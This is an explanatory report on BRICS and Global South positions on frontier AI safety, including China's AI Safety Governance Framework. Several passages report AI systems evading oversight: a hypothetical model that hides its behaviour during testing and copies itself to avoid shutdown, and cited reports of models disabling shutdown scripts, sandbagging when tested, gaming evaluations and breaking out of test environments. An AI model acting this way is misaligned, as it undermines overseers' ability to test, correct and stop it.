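# How BRICS and Global South States Position Themselves on Frontier AI Safety

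## BRICS, the Global South and the ways a state takes a position on AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from such models. BRICS, a forum that Brazil, Russia, India and China founded, now has eleven listed members with about half of the world's people, and many more governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East consider themselves part of a "Global South". An international rule on frontier AI could hardly be called global unless many of these governments accepted it. They have taken positions on AI in speeches, joint declarations, summit signatures, UN votes, memberships and national laws.

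### What frontier AI safety covers

One of its two main concerns is misuse that could kill many people. In 2025, several developers put extra safeguards on new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

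The other concern is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a model might detect that it is being tested and give only harmless answers, so its developer releases it. When the operators later try to switch it off, it copies itself to other machines and keeps running. The escape is hypothetical, but there is some evidence for the behaviour during testing. Bengio and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that systems still lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

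Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is narrower than either concern. A cyberattack that used frontier AI to shut down hospitals across a country would be a severe harm, but the country could recover. A government can therefore worry a good deal about frontier AI without holding any view on extinction.

Bias in automated decisions, job loss and disinformation are nearer harms. Ordinary systems already in wide use can cause them, and courts, labour ministries and election authorities have some experience with similar problems. The line between these harms and frontier risks is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks, but kept chapters on the labour market and AI-written persuasion. Governments also draw the line in different places.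 In a foreword to the same assessment, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, tied AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called fair access to computing power and data essential. A minister's mention of "safety" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to severe harm from the most capable models.

### How BRICS works

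An economist at Goldman Sachs coined the acronym BRIC in 2001 for four fast-growing economies. The four governments then turned the grouping into a forum. Their foreign ministers first met in 2006 and their leaders in 2009, and South Africa joined in 2011. In August 2023 the leaders invited six more countries, one of which, Argentina, declined. Indonesia joined in January 2025. BRICS Brasil's *About the BRICS*, on the official site of Brazil's 2025 chairmanship, lists eleven members: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

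BRICS has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or budget of its own, according to BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS*. It therefore has no staff to follow up on its leaders' declarations, and no treaty under which one member could hold another to them.

The BRICS chair changes every January, and the country holding it sets the year's priorities and organises the summit, which gives it considerable influence over whether AI is discussed. Russia held the chair in 2024 and Brazil in 2025, when the leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance. India took over for 2026, and MY Bharat's *About Meeting*, a government page on the summit, counts this as its fourth turn. China will follow in 2027, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, so the agenda will be set by the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. The chair has so far rotated among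 the five countries in the acronym, and the members have yet to settle how to include the six newer ones.

BRICS decisions need consensus, so any member can block a joint declaration. This nearly happened at the September 2026 summit in New Delhi. CNA's *India hosts BRICS summit as Iran war tests bloc unity* (2026) reported that the US-led war on Iran had split the members, with Iran and the United Arab Emirates on opposing sides. Talks on the text continued until the last moment, and the leaders adopted it only after back-channel negotiations, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). In the declaration, published by the Chilean outlet El Ciudadano as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders again name consensus as part of the "BRICS spirit".

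States can agree on a consensus text like this despite deep disagreement, because drafters can word it to avoid the dispute. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders only "recall our national positions" on the war in Ukraine, which commits nobody to anything new. If members cannot agree on a joint declaration, the chair can instead issue a statement in its own name. The foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May 2026 ended with a chair's statement. The document's heading shows whether a BRICS passage on AI comes from a joint declaration or a chair's statement, so it is worth checking first.

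BRICS also has ten partner countries: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. The leaders created this status at their 2024 summit in Kazan. Partners are invited to the leaders' summit and the foreign ministers' meetings, and can attend other meetings only if the members agree. According to BRICS Brasil, partners may endorse a declaration, but only members take part in the consensus that produces it. A BRICS text on AI is therefore evidence of Nigeria's or Vietnam's position only if that government has endorsed it.

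### Is Saudi Arabia a member?

Official sources, sometimes within one government, disagree on whether Saudi Arabia has joined BRICS. In 2023, BRICS leaders invited it to join from January 2024. Mentions of membership then appeared in Saudi media and soon disappeared, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, and a Saudi minister said the kingdom was still considering the offer. When South Africa's foreign minister announced that the Saudis had confirmed their membership, a Saudi official source publicly denied it.

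Brazil's official site nevertheless counts Saudi Arabia as a member. Indian government publications are inconsistent. The Ministry of External Affairs' brief *BRICS 2025* lists Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE as the countries that joined in January 2024 and omits Saudi Arabia, while the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) counts eleven members and includes Saudi Arabia among the new ones. Saudi media reports are also inconsistent. Arab News' *Saudi deputy foreign minister attends BRICS meeting in Brazil* says the kingdom is not a member. Saudi Gazette's *Prince Faisal leads Saudi delegation attending BRICS Summit in Brazil* (2025) describes it as "an invited country to join the BRICS group", but two paragraphs later lists it as part of the enlarged alliance. The official Saudi news agency again called the kingdom an invited country in a dispatch on the 2026 summit, which Alyaum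 published as *نيابة عن ولي العهد.. وزير الخارجية يصل الهند لترؤس وفد المملكة* (2026).

In practice, a study of AI policy should keep Saudi Arabia on the list of eleven but infer very little about Saudi policy from a BRICS declaration, because the Saudi government has left open whether it took part in the consensus as a member.

### The Global South as a political name

Neither geography nor income explains which countries count as the Global South. BRICS Brasil defines it as developing countries "primarily located in the Southern Hemisphere", yet India, China, Egypt and Ethiopia all lie north of the equator, and Australia and New Zealand, which lie well south of it, are never included. Output per head, adjusted for prices, is about 88,000 dollars a year in the UAE and about 5,000 in Ethiopia. Russia, a former superpower with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, belongs to BRICS,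 which presents itself as a forum of Global South countries.

The official definition groups the countries of the Global South by their shared aims: more bargaining power in international bodies, less dependence on developed countries, and reform of the global economic and political order. "Global South" is therefore a political name, and a useful one for whoever can speak under it. In Rio, the BRICS leaders wrote that their countries play "a pivotal role in voicing the concerns and priorities of the Global South", but most Global South countries are outside BRICS and did not help write that statement. Governments in the Global South range from Gulf monarchies that can pay for large data centres to states where few people use AI, and they may disagree about its dangers even if they share a complaint about who writes the rules.

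### Who can build a frontier model

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China comes next. Its developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind the leading American models. No other BRICS member has a comparable developer, though Russian, Indian and Emirati organisations train their own, far less capable language models.

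A table of examples in Bengio and colleagues gives a rough idea of where language systems come from. Of the twelve it names, five are Chinese, three are American, and the other four come from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. The table is a year old and is not a ranking, but China is the only BRICS member with a language system in it. Cost is a large part of the reason, since building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. It also takes very large amounts of data and computing power, and staff whom few countries have.

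Open-weight models ease this constraint somewhat. A ministry or university that could never train a frontier model can download a Chinese one and adapt it. But nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, so even a country with little or no AI industry can be exposed to misuse.

If BRICS members signed a joint declaration promising to restrain the training of frontier models, China would be restricting its own companies, while most other members would, for now, be agreeing to limits on developers in other countries.

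### What a position costs a government

The best guide to how much weight a piece of evidence can bear is how hard it would be for the government to back out of what it said or did. A government can drop some statements without anyone noticing, but for others it would have to answer to its allies, a parliament or its own industry. The usual forms of evidence are listed below, roughly from the easiest to abandon to the hardest.

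| Evidence | What the government gives up | Where readers go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Very little; the next minister can say something else | They take one speaker for the whole government |
| Consensus text | Some bargaining effort, with the responsibility spread over everyone | They take the text for each member's own view |
| Summit signature | Its name on a public list, usually without a legal duty | They take the signature for a plan to act |
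| Recorded vote | The comfort of vagueness: yes, no or abstention, in public | They take a vote on a whole resolution for a view on one clause |
| Treaty membership | Some freedom of action, and often money | They assume the state joined for the sake of safety |
| Domestic law | Political effort at home, enforcement, burdens on local firms | They take a law on nearer harms for a law on frontier AI |

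A recorded vote on an AI resolution in the UN General Assembly ranks above a signature on a summit declaration, although neither text binds states, because the vote puts opposition on record. A government that dislikes a summit text can leave it unsigned and give no reason, but a delegation that wants to stop a resolution has to vote against it under its own country's name, and the UN publishes the result.

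The ranking also measures only how much each step demands of a state. A president's speech demands less than a consensus text, but it can be far more informative because everybody knows whose view it is. A head of government who warns plainly about losing control of AI reveals more about that government's position than a paragraph acceptable to eleven governments could. Steps that demand more may be less relevant to frontier AI safety. A data protection act with heavy fines is a serious commitment, but it may have no bearing on biological weapons or on systems that escape control. Membership of an organisation can also be weak evidence of a state's position on safety, because states may join the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or the US-led supply-chain group Pax Silica, for computing power, investment or good relations with the sponsor.

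The evidence that a government holds a position is strongest when its statements and actions both support that position and concern the same danger. If a government speaks abroad about catastrophic risk but legislates at home only on deepfakes, the law is the better sign of its priorities, though the speech may still be sincere.

### Silence and absence

Much of the record consists of things governments did not do, which are harder to interpret. A missing signature may mean that a government objects to the text, but it may also mean that the host did not invite it, that its foreign ministry has only two people for all of technology policy, or that an election was under way. If a consensus text omits a topic, one member may have blocked it or nobody may have proposed it. UN votes are more informative because they distinguish abstaining, which is a deliberate choice, from not voting, which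 may only mean that the delegation was absent.

The assessment by Bengio and colleagues lists in its opening pages the countries that nominated experts to its advisory panel. They include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia or Iran. Absence from the list is weak evidence that a government takes little interest in the risks, since the United States, whose companies build the leading models, is also missing. Nor does inclusion prove much, because the assessment states that the panel endorses no particular policy.

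A government's silence is informative when it has clearly had more than one chance to choose and comparable governments have chosen. Saudi Arabia's response to its BRICS invitation meets that test. Argentina refused the same invitation, while Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE accepted. Saudi Arabia has not given a clear answer in three years, though it still sends ministers to the meetings. This is good evidence that it wants to keep its options open, but it doesn't show what its government thinks of frontier AI.

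## Why many governments put access and sovereignty beside or above catastrophic risk

Officials in the Global South often discuss AI safety together with access to AI, as India's technology minister has done. *AI and the Global South* (2026), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, similarly argues that these countries need flexible rules that suit their own needs, with safeguards that leave room for innovation. The arguments below come mostly from researchers, who have worked out the reasoning in more detail. A ministry may agree with only part of an argument, or have motives that it does not publish.

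### Harms that people already suffer

AI already harms people in poorer countries. Their governments have few specialists and little money to spare, and forecasts of catastrophe are uncertain. These governments should therefore deal with present harms first, including exclusion from AI's benefits.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defends a moderate version of this argument. The 25 researchers and practitioners who wrote it count existential risk as part of AI safety, but worry that influential states will concentrate on technical problems and neglect social and economic harms. They report that AI-altered audio clips and bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections, and that deepfakes and AI-written hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. They are also concerned about jobs. Kenya has almost two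 million digital workers, according to an industry association, and the African telecoms company MTN already uses a chatbot to handle customers' queries.

Much of this evidence comes from press reports, which rarely separate what AI added from what people would have spread on social media anyway. Still, a minister in Nairobi might understandably worry more about elections and jobs than about operators losing control of a model.

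Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, reply that a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it. They argue that loss of control over a very capable system could cause mass death, possibly human extinction. They also expect lesser disasters, such as more destructive wars and longer-lasting dictatorships, to do the most damage where state institutions are weak.

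Segun and colleagues recall that during two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, misinformation led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. If someone used AI to design a new pathogen, doctors there might face the same distrust. Kenya and Ghana have weak defences against cybercrime, which would also leave them exposed to more capable attackers. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, and criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams.

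This reply depends on analogy with smaller disasters, because nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. It also doesn't imply that a small ministry should move its staff from election disinformation to loss of control over AI, which the ministry could do little about alone. But the ministry does have a reason to care what limits the American and Chinese governments set for their developers.

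### Rules written by the leading countries

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that the countries and companies with the most advanced AI have the most influence over laws and technical standards. They write rules that suit their own economies, and others often have to adapt. Strict rules could therefore preserve the leaders' advantage, even if the rules' purpose is safety.

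Their main example is the European Union, whose data protection law became a model for other countries and whose AI Act may have a similar effect. They add that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are gaining influence although most developing countries had no part in them. This evidence is about general regulation, but the concern also applies to frontier AI. For example, a treaty that forbade anyone to train a model above a certain size would protect American and Chinese companies from newcomers if those companies had already passed that size and could keep selling their existing models.

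Medicine offers a precedent. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes how TRIPS, a 1990s trade agreement, required countries to protect patents, including those on drugs, for at least 20 years. As HIV/AIDS spread in South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere, developing countries campaigned for more freedom to put public health first. In 2001, World Trade Organization members confirmed that governments could license other manufacturers to make patented drugs, and in 2003 they let countries without enough manufacturing capacity import such drugs. The original rule burdened poorer countries, but they won changes to it within a decade.

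GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives two practical reasons for policymakers in rich countries to talk among themselves: small, similar groups can agree faster, and only a few countries produce most of the cutting-edge technology. Abungu and colleagues answer in their 2023 paper that governments that have to fight for a voice will distrust the result and may not support it.

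The main reply to the lock-in argument is that countries outside the race may have the most to gain from limits on it. In 2024 Abungu and colleagues argued that most of the economic gains from highly capable AI would go to rich countries and China, while automation would erode the advantage that poorer countries get from cheap labour. They expected the gap to widen as models improved. If so, limiting the leading developers would slow that process, and a country with no such developer would give up little. This argument is stronger for Uganda than for India or the UAE, which hope to build advanced models. Even Uganda would lose something if the limit delayed a useful medical system, so a fair agreement would probably have to combine restraint with access to existing models.

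### Concentration as a danger of its own

A handful of companies in a few countries control the chips, data centres and models that everyone else needs. Whoever controls them can raise prices, collect data or cut off a customer. On this view, the concentration of advanced AI is a danger even if every model works as its developer intended.

The concentration is well documented. LaForge (2024) wrote in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that the American company Nvidia held as much as 95% of the market for AI chips, and that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. Okolo and Raji add that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. The evidence that suppliers abuse this position is weaker. Segun and colleagues mention reports from 2020 that Huawei cameras were used to spy on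 the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, an allegation the Chinese government denied.

Segun and colleagues see both American and Chinese suppliers as threats to African control over AI. This is awkward for BRICS because a member that wants to depend less on American companies may end up depending on Chinese ones. By Okolo and Raji's figures, China holds about 70% of the world's AI patents and the United States holds 14%.

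Spreading the technology more widely, for instance through open-weight models, is the obvious remedy, but without safeguards it also spreads risk. Segun and colleagues, who want more African control over AI, cite a monitoring group that archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and violent extremists. Propaganda is far less dangerous than a biological weapon, but open-weight models are available to people who want to produce either. Companies may also move to wherever the rules are weakest, which is one reason Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, gives for including the Global South in international agreements.

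Wider access and safeguards can go together. In a 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues propose that countries such as India and Singapore regulate developers who adapt the most advanced open models. These developers would have to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency, though small developers could start with less demanding assessments. A developer whose assessment showed a severe risk would need approval before release. Abungu and colleagues concede that the scheme needs a capable agency, which many countries lack.

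### Governing models a country cannot build

A government has to be able to examine a model to regulate it properly. Examining a frontier model takes computing power and specialists, and many governments have neither. They should therefore build their own capacity before they take on detailed safety rules, and ask richer countries to help.

Segun and colleagues support this by noting that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, so its researchers struggle to run the automated tests that make up much of the work of AI safety institutes elsewhere. They also cite an index of responsible AI in which only 11 of the 41 African countries covered showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya showed it in all three of government policy, government action and the work of outside groups. The index stopped collecting data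 in November 2023, so it misses later steps such as South Africa's draft policy framework of 2024. But activity by a university or charity was enough for a country to count, so the figure of 11 is a generous measure of government activity.

Their plan has five parts: policy that starts from the human rights of the most vulnerable, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early-warning system that would detect deepfakes and organised disinformation in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum, which the union's AI strategy also calls for. Loss of control gets less attention, and the section where it appears covers military drones, mercenaries and terrorist groups but not a model that evades its operators. The institute is the part closest to frontier AI safety, since they want it to obtain enough computing power to test frontier models itself.

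Okolo and Raji start from more basic gaps in schooling and internet access. They cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. They recommend that governments invest in research and policy skills, and they call for resources to be redistributed and for a real share in international decisions. These are sensible development goals, but some would take decades to reach, while frontier models improve within months.

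Domestic capacity alone would not be enough. In 2024 Abungu and colleagues pointed out that people can use a virtual private network to reach a blocked model, and that the data centres running it may be abroad. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments while the systems are still in development.

A country may also have some influence without a frontier model of its own. According to the 2023 paper by Abungu and colleagues, developers may, for example, want to use the country's data centres, hire its workers to rate a model's answers, or rely on its programmers to adapt open models. Each gives the government something to regulate. This may not bring much influence, because a developer can often move the work to another country or use another AI system to rate the answers.

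### What the public thinks

People in developing countries are generally more hopeful about AI, which might explain why their governments say less about its dangers. In 2026 the pollster Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who expected AI to make society worse. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Loss of human control was among the most common fears, though that result combines all 15 countries.

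Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* shows a similar divide. People in emerging economies trust AI more and are more likely to find existing safeguards adequate, even after the researchers adjust for age and education. The pattern is strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In 2024, Abungu and colleagues treated this kind of trust as a weakness because people who trust a system are easier to manipulate.

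Brazil does not fit a simple split between rich and poor countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, including 28,333 outside the United States, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited (*How People Around the World View AI*). About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, roughly the same share as in the United States and Italy and well above the 25-country median of 34%. The share was lowest in India (19%) and South Korea (16%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in the United States, it was 52%. Brazilians may well expect AI to improve society and still worry about it in their own lives, which would reconcile Pew's result with Public First's.

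Public opinion is also changing. Nervousness about AI products rose most sharply in India between 2024 and 2025, by 14 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). However, some Indian figures need caution. The polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries online in spring 2026, warned that its Indian respondents were more urban and better off than the population. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) also found that most research on attitudes to AI covers rich countries.

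Governments do not simply follow these opinions. South Korea had the least worried public in Pew's survey, yet its government founded an AI safety institute and hosted an international safety summit in 2024. Indian opinion and policy seem to match, since few Indians are mainly worried and the government stresses access, but that may be a coincidence. Pew asked about daily life and Public First asked about society as a whole, so neither survey can show whether citizens agree with a government that says little about extinction.

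### Who decides and who benefits

Only one of the four arguments, the one about present harms, depends on extreme risks being unlikely or far off. A government can believe that AI might escape human control and still refuse rules it had no part in writing, or want its own scientists to test the models. Some researchers hold both views. Abungu and Adan, for example, wrote about catastrophic risk in 2023 and also co-wrote the African safety agenda.

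India took a comparable position on climate change at the 2015 Paris conference. As Abungu and colleagues recount, Prime Minister Narendra Modi accepted the need to cut emissions but insisted that rich countries cut the most and leave poorer ones room to grow. The Paris Agreement reflects this by calling for economy-wide absolute cuts from developed countries and only encouraging developing countries to move towards them. A government could likewise accept the danger of frontier AI and demand that the countries with the most advanced developers bear most of the burden of reducing it.

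## China: safety rules at home and proposals abroad

Among BRICS members, China would bear most of the burden of limiting frontier AI. President Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control, and China's cybersecurity standards committee has described how it might escape that control. But the rules that bind Chinese companies mainly cover services offered to the public, while the official texts on extreme risk are only guidance.

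### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's fullest official account of extreme AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, has published a version every September since 2024. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, guided the work on version 3.0, and one of its technical centres helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is therefore a good guide to official thinking, but it is not a law. On the state television programme *News 1+1* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies.

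TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among the risks, under ethics. The committee worried that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and start "attempting to seize control from humans". It was more concrete about misuse, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

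The countermeasures TC260 suggested were also stronger on misuse than on loss of control. It advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training sets and to get better at tracing who uses their systems and for what. It also proposed a register of systems with computing and reasoning capacity above a threshold it did not specify. Against loss of control, it offered little beyond emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. These might stop a faulty hospital system but would hardly help against a model that had already copied itself to other machines.

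China Daily (2025) reported that Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In their Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In one passage they quote, however, "loss of control" refers to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a misuse problem.

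The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better ones, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. In 2024 the committee promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The new version adds threats to human survival and development to that list. The committee also wants to study common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

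In the new version, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and carried on with their task, and of others that hid their abilities once they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control, interrupt and test. The new version covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) separately and adds an appendix on managing their risks.

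TC260 calls the promotion of innovation and development the "first priority", as it did in similar words in 2024. Both versions also list foreign export controls as a risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official calling for AI *anquan* may mean protection against a runaway model, a cyberattack or an American chip ban.

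Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also worked on version 3.0, described an enforcement system of three checks in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies assess their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The tests are meant to change as the technology does. This would be a sensible design for frontier models, but its value depends on which dangers the testers look for and what happens when a model fails.

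### Binding rules and voluntary promises

China was early to regulate generative AI, issuing its Interim Measures for generative AI services in 2023. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in 2025. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites both as examples of how China uses labelling and safety assessments to reduce risk. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous system that escaped from a laboratory before its release.

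The newest binding rules also govern services. Interim measures on human-like interactive services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in mid-July 2026, according to the Chinese industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026). These measures have little to do with biological weapons or models escaping human control, though they may well protect lonely or young users.

China still has no general AI law. The legislature has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws, as in its 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law. That revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. In July 2026, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up AI legislation. But the main new laws in the batch that the legislature's standing committee voted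 on in November concerned cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic. The committee also ratified the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among these first signatories. The signatories promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, to have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses, and to tell the public about the models' limits.

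The commitments let companies define their own "realistic safety risk baselines" and set no penalties. For large models, the text prioritizes testing general reasoning and performance in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention testing whether models can help with weapons. It mentions "uncontrollable elements" only as a subject for research, alongside bias and discrimination.

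An expanded version in July 2025 added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks, as the technology site ITHome (2025) reported. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that runs the alliance's secretariat, said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

### From the 2023 Initiative to Xi's speeches in 2026

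Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, the Chinese government called on developers to keep AI under human control and said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. The Initiative also shaped China's domestic guidance, because TC260 wrote its first framework to implement it.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a thirteen-point road map that covers safety alongside infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The plan names the United Nations as the "main channel" for global governance. Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was established a year later.

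Xi spoke at the same Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. The first of four points in his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) is about openness and growth, and he asks countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second is about risk, and he says governments should set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". TC260 repeated this almost word for word in version 3.0 two months later.

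Immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials often use this phrase to criticize American export controls. He then said that Global South countries need help with capacity-building, to avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI". He did not mention extinction or propose any limit on how capable a model may become.

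His specific offers all concerned development. Over five years, China is to give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, set up application centres with BRICS and five regional organisations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. At the conference, China's main planning agency issued a separate action plan for AI cooperation. According to the industry weekly, one of the plan's eight headings is cooperation on safety, and the others include data, computing power, open source and skills.

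Xi went further on open source at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, where he proposed a BRICS "community" for open-source AI, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times report. Members would cooperate on developing and applying large language models, and China would run seminars and training courses for them. Xi presented open models as an alternative to closed American ones and criticised countries that use blacklists and technology curbs. He also spoke of balancing development and security. The leaders' joint declaration did not explicitly endorse his proposal.

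The offer has advantages for most BRICS members because a ministry can adapt a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers without sending its data abroad, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. But members would still rely on Chinese companies for the next model.

### Releasing weights and controlling dangerous capabilities

Open weights make several of China's safety measures harder to apply. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block a user or fix a fault for everyone at once. After it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately. The developer does not know who has the model, so it is almost impossible to follow TC260's 2024 advice to trace the end use of AI systems.

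In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also lists weaknesses of closed models: the manufacturer alone sets the rules, outsiders can hardly audit the models, and users cannot adjust them. This comparison is fair but incomplete, because a government can order a company to open a closed model to auditors but cannot recall released weights.

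The safety of an open model therefore depends almost entirely on the tests before release. Suppose a developer finds no sign that its new model can help with a biological weapon, and publishes the weights. Six months later, someone trains the model further on specialist data and gets much better answers. The developer could restrict access if the model were closed, but once the weights are public it can only hold back the next version.

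China could resolve this tension by sharing most models and withholding the most dangerous capabilities. There is a hint of this in the summary of Xi's New Delhi visit, which mentions official commentary that China "should restrict access to the most powerful AI model features". The summary gives no author, place of publication or list of features. This is too little evidence to establish a policy, and Xi's Shanghai speech contains no such restriction.

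The idea would fit earlier official guidance, though. In 2024 TC260 recommended that developers cut features people might abuse and follow export-control rules when providing models abroad. A possible example from industry is the Chinese company Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model, which AI Safety in China (2026) reported in September 2026. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step, which gives it time to find problems before the model is widely available. If Chinese companies made this their normal practice for their strongest models, the BRICS community might receive open models that were good but not the best.

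### Testing and disclosure

In July 2025 CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine as medium risk and four as lower risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In 2026 the industry alliance began recruiting companies for a new round. ChinAI notes that the tests have found high risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous. A government that wants to adopt a Chinese model will therefore often be unable to find out how that model performed.

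Officials admit that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, told CCTV News in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. The guardrail tests matter most for frontier AI safety, because guardrails stop a model from answering requests for help with a weapon. Wang's remark is more informative than a general promise of safety, since the regulator has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own gaps.

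Chinese companies also publish little about what they would do if a model became dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy. Such a policy sets out how a company will keep severe risks at an acceptable level. None of the twelve is Chinese, although they include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the UAE. The list is undated, so a recent Chinese policy could be missing. Companies may also have internal rules, but outsiders cannot check those.

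Meanwhile, the models are becoming more capable. Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026 and reported in its newsletter a month later that the risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform also covers models from outside China, so the findings are not specific to Chinese developers, but they make the gaps in testing and disclosure more serious.

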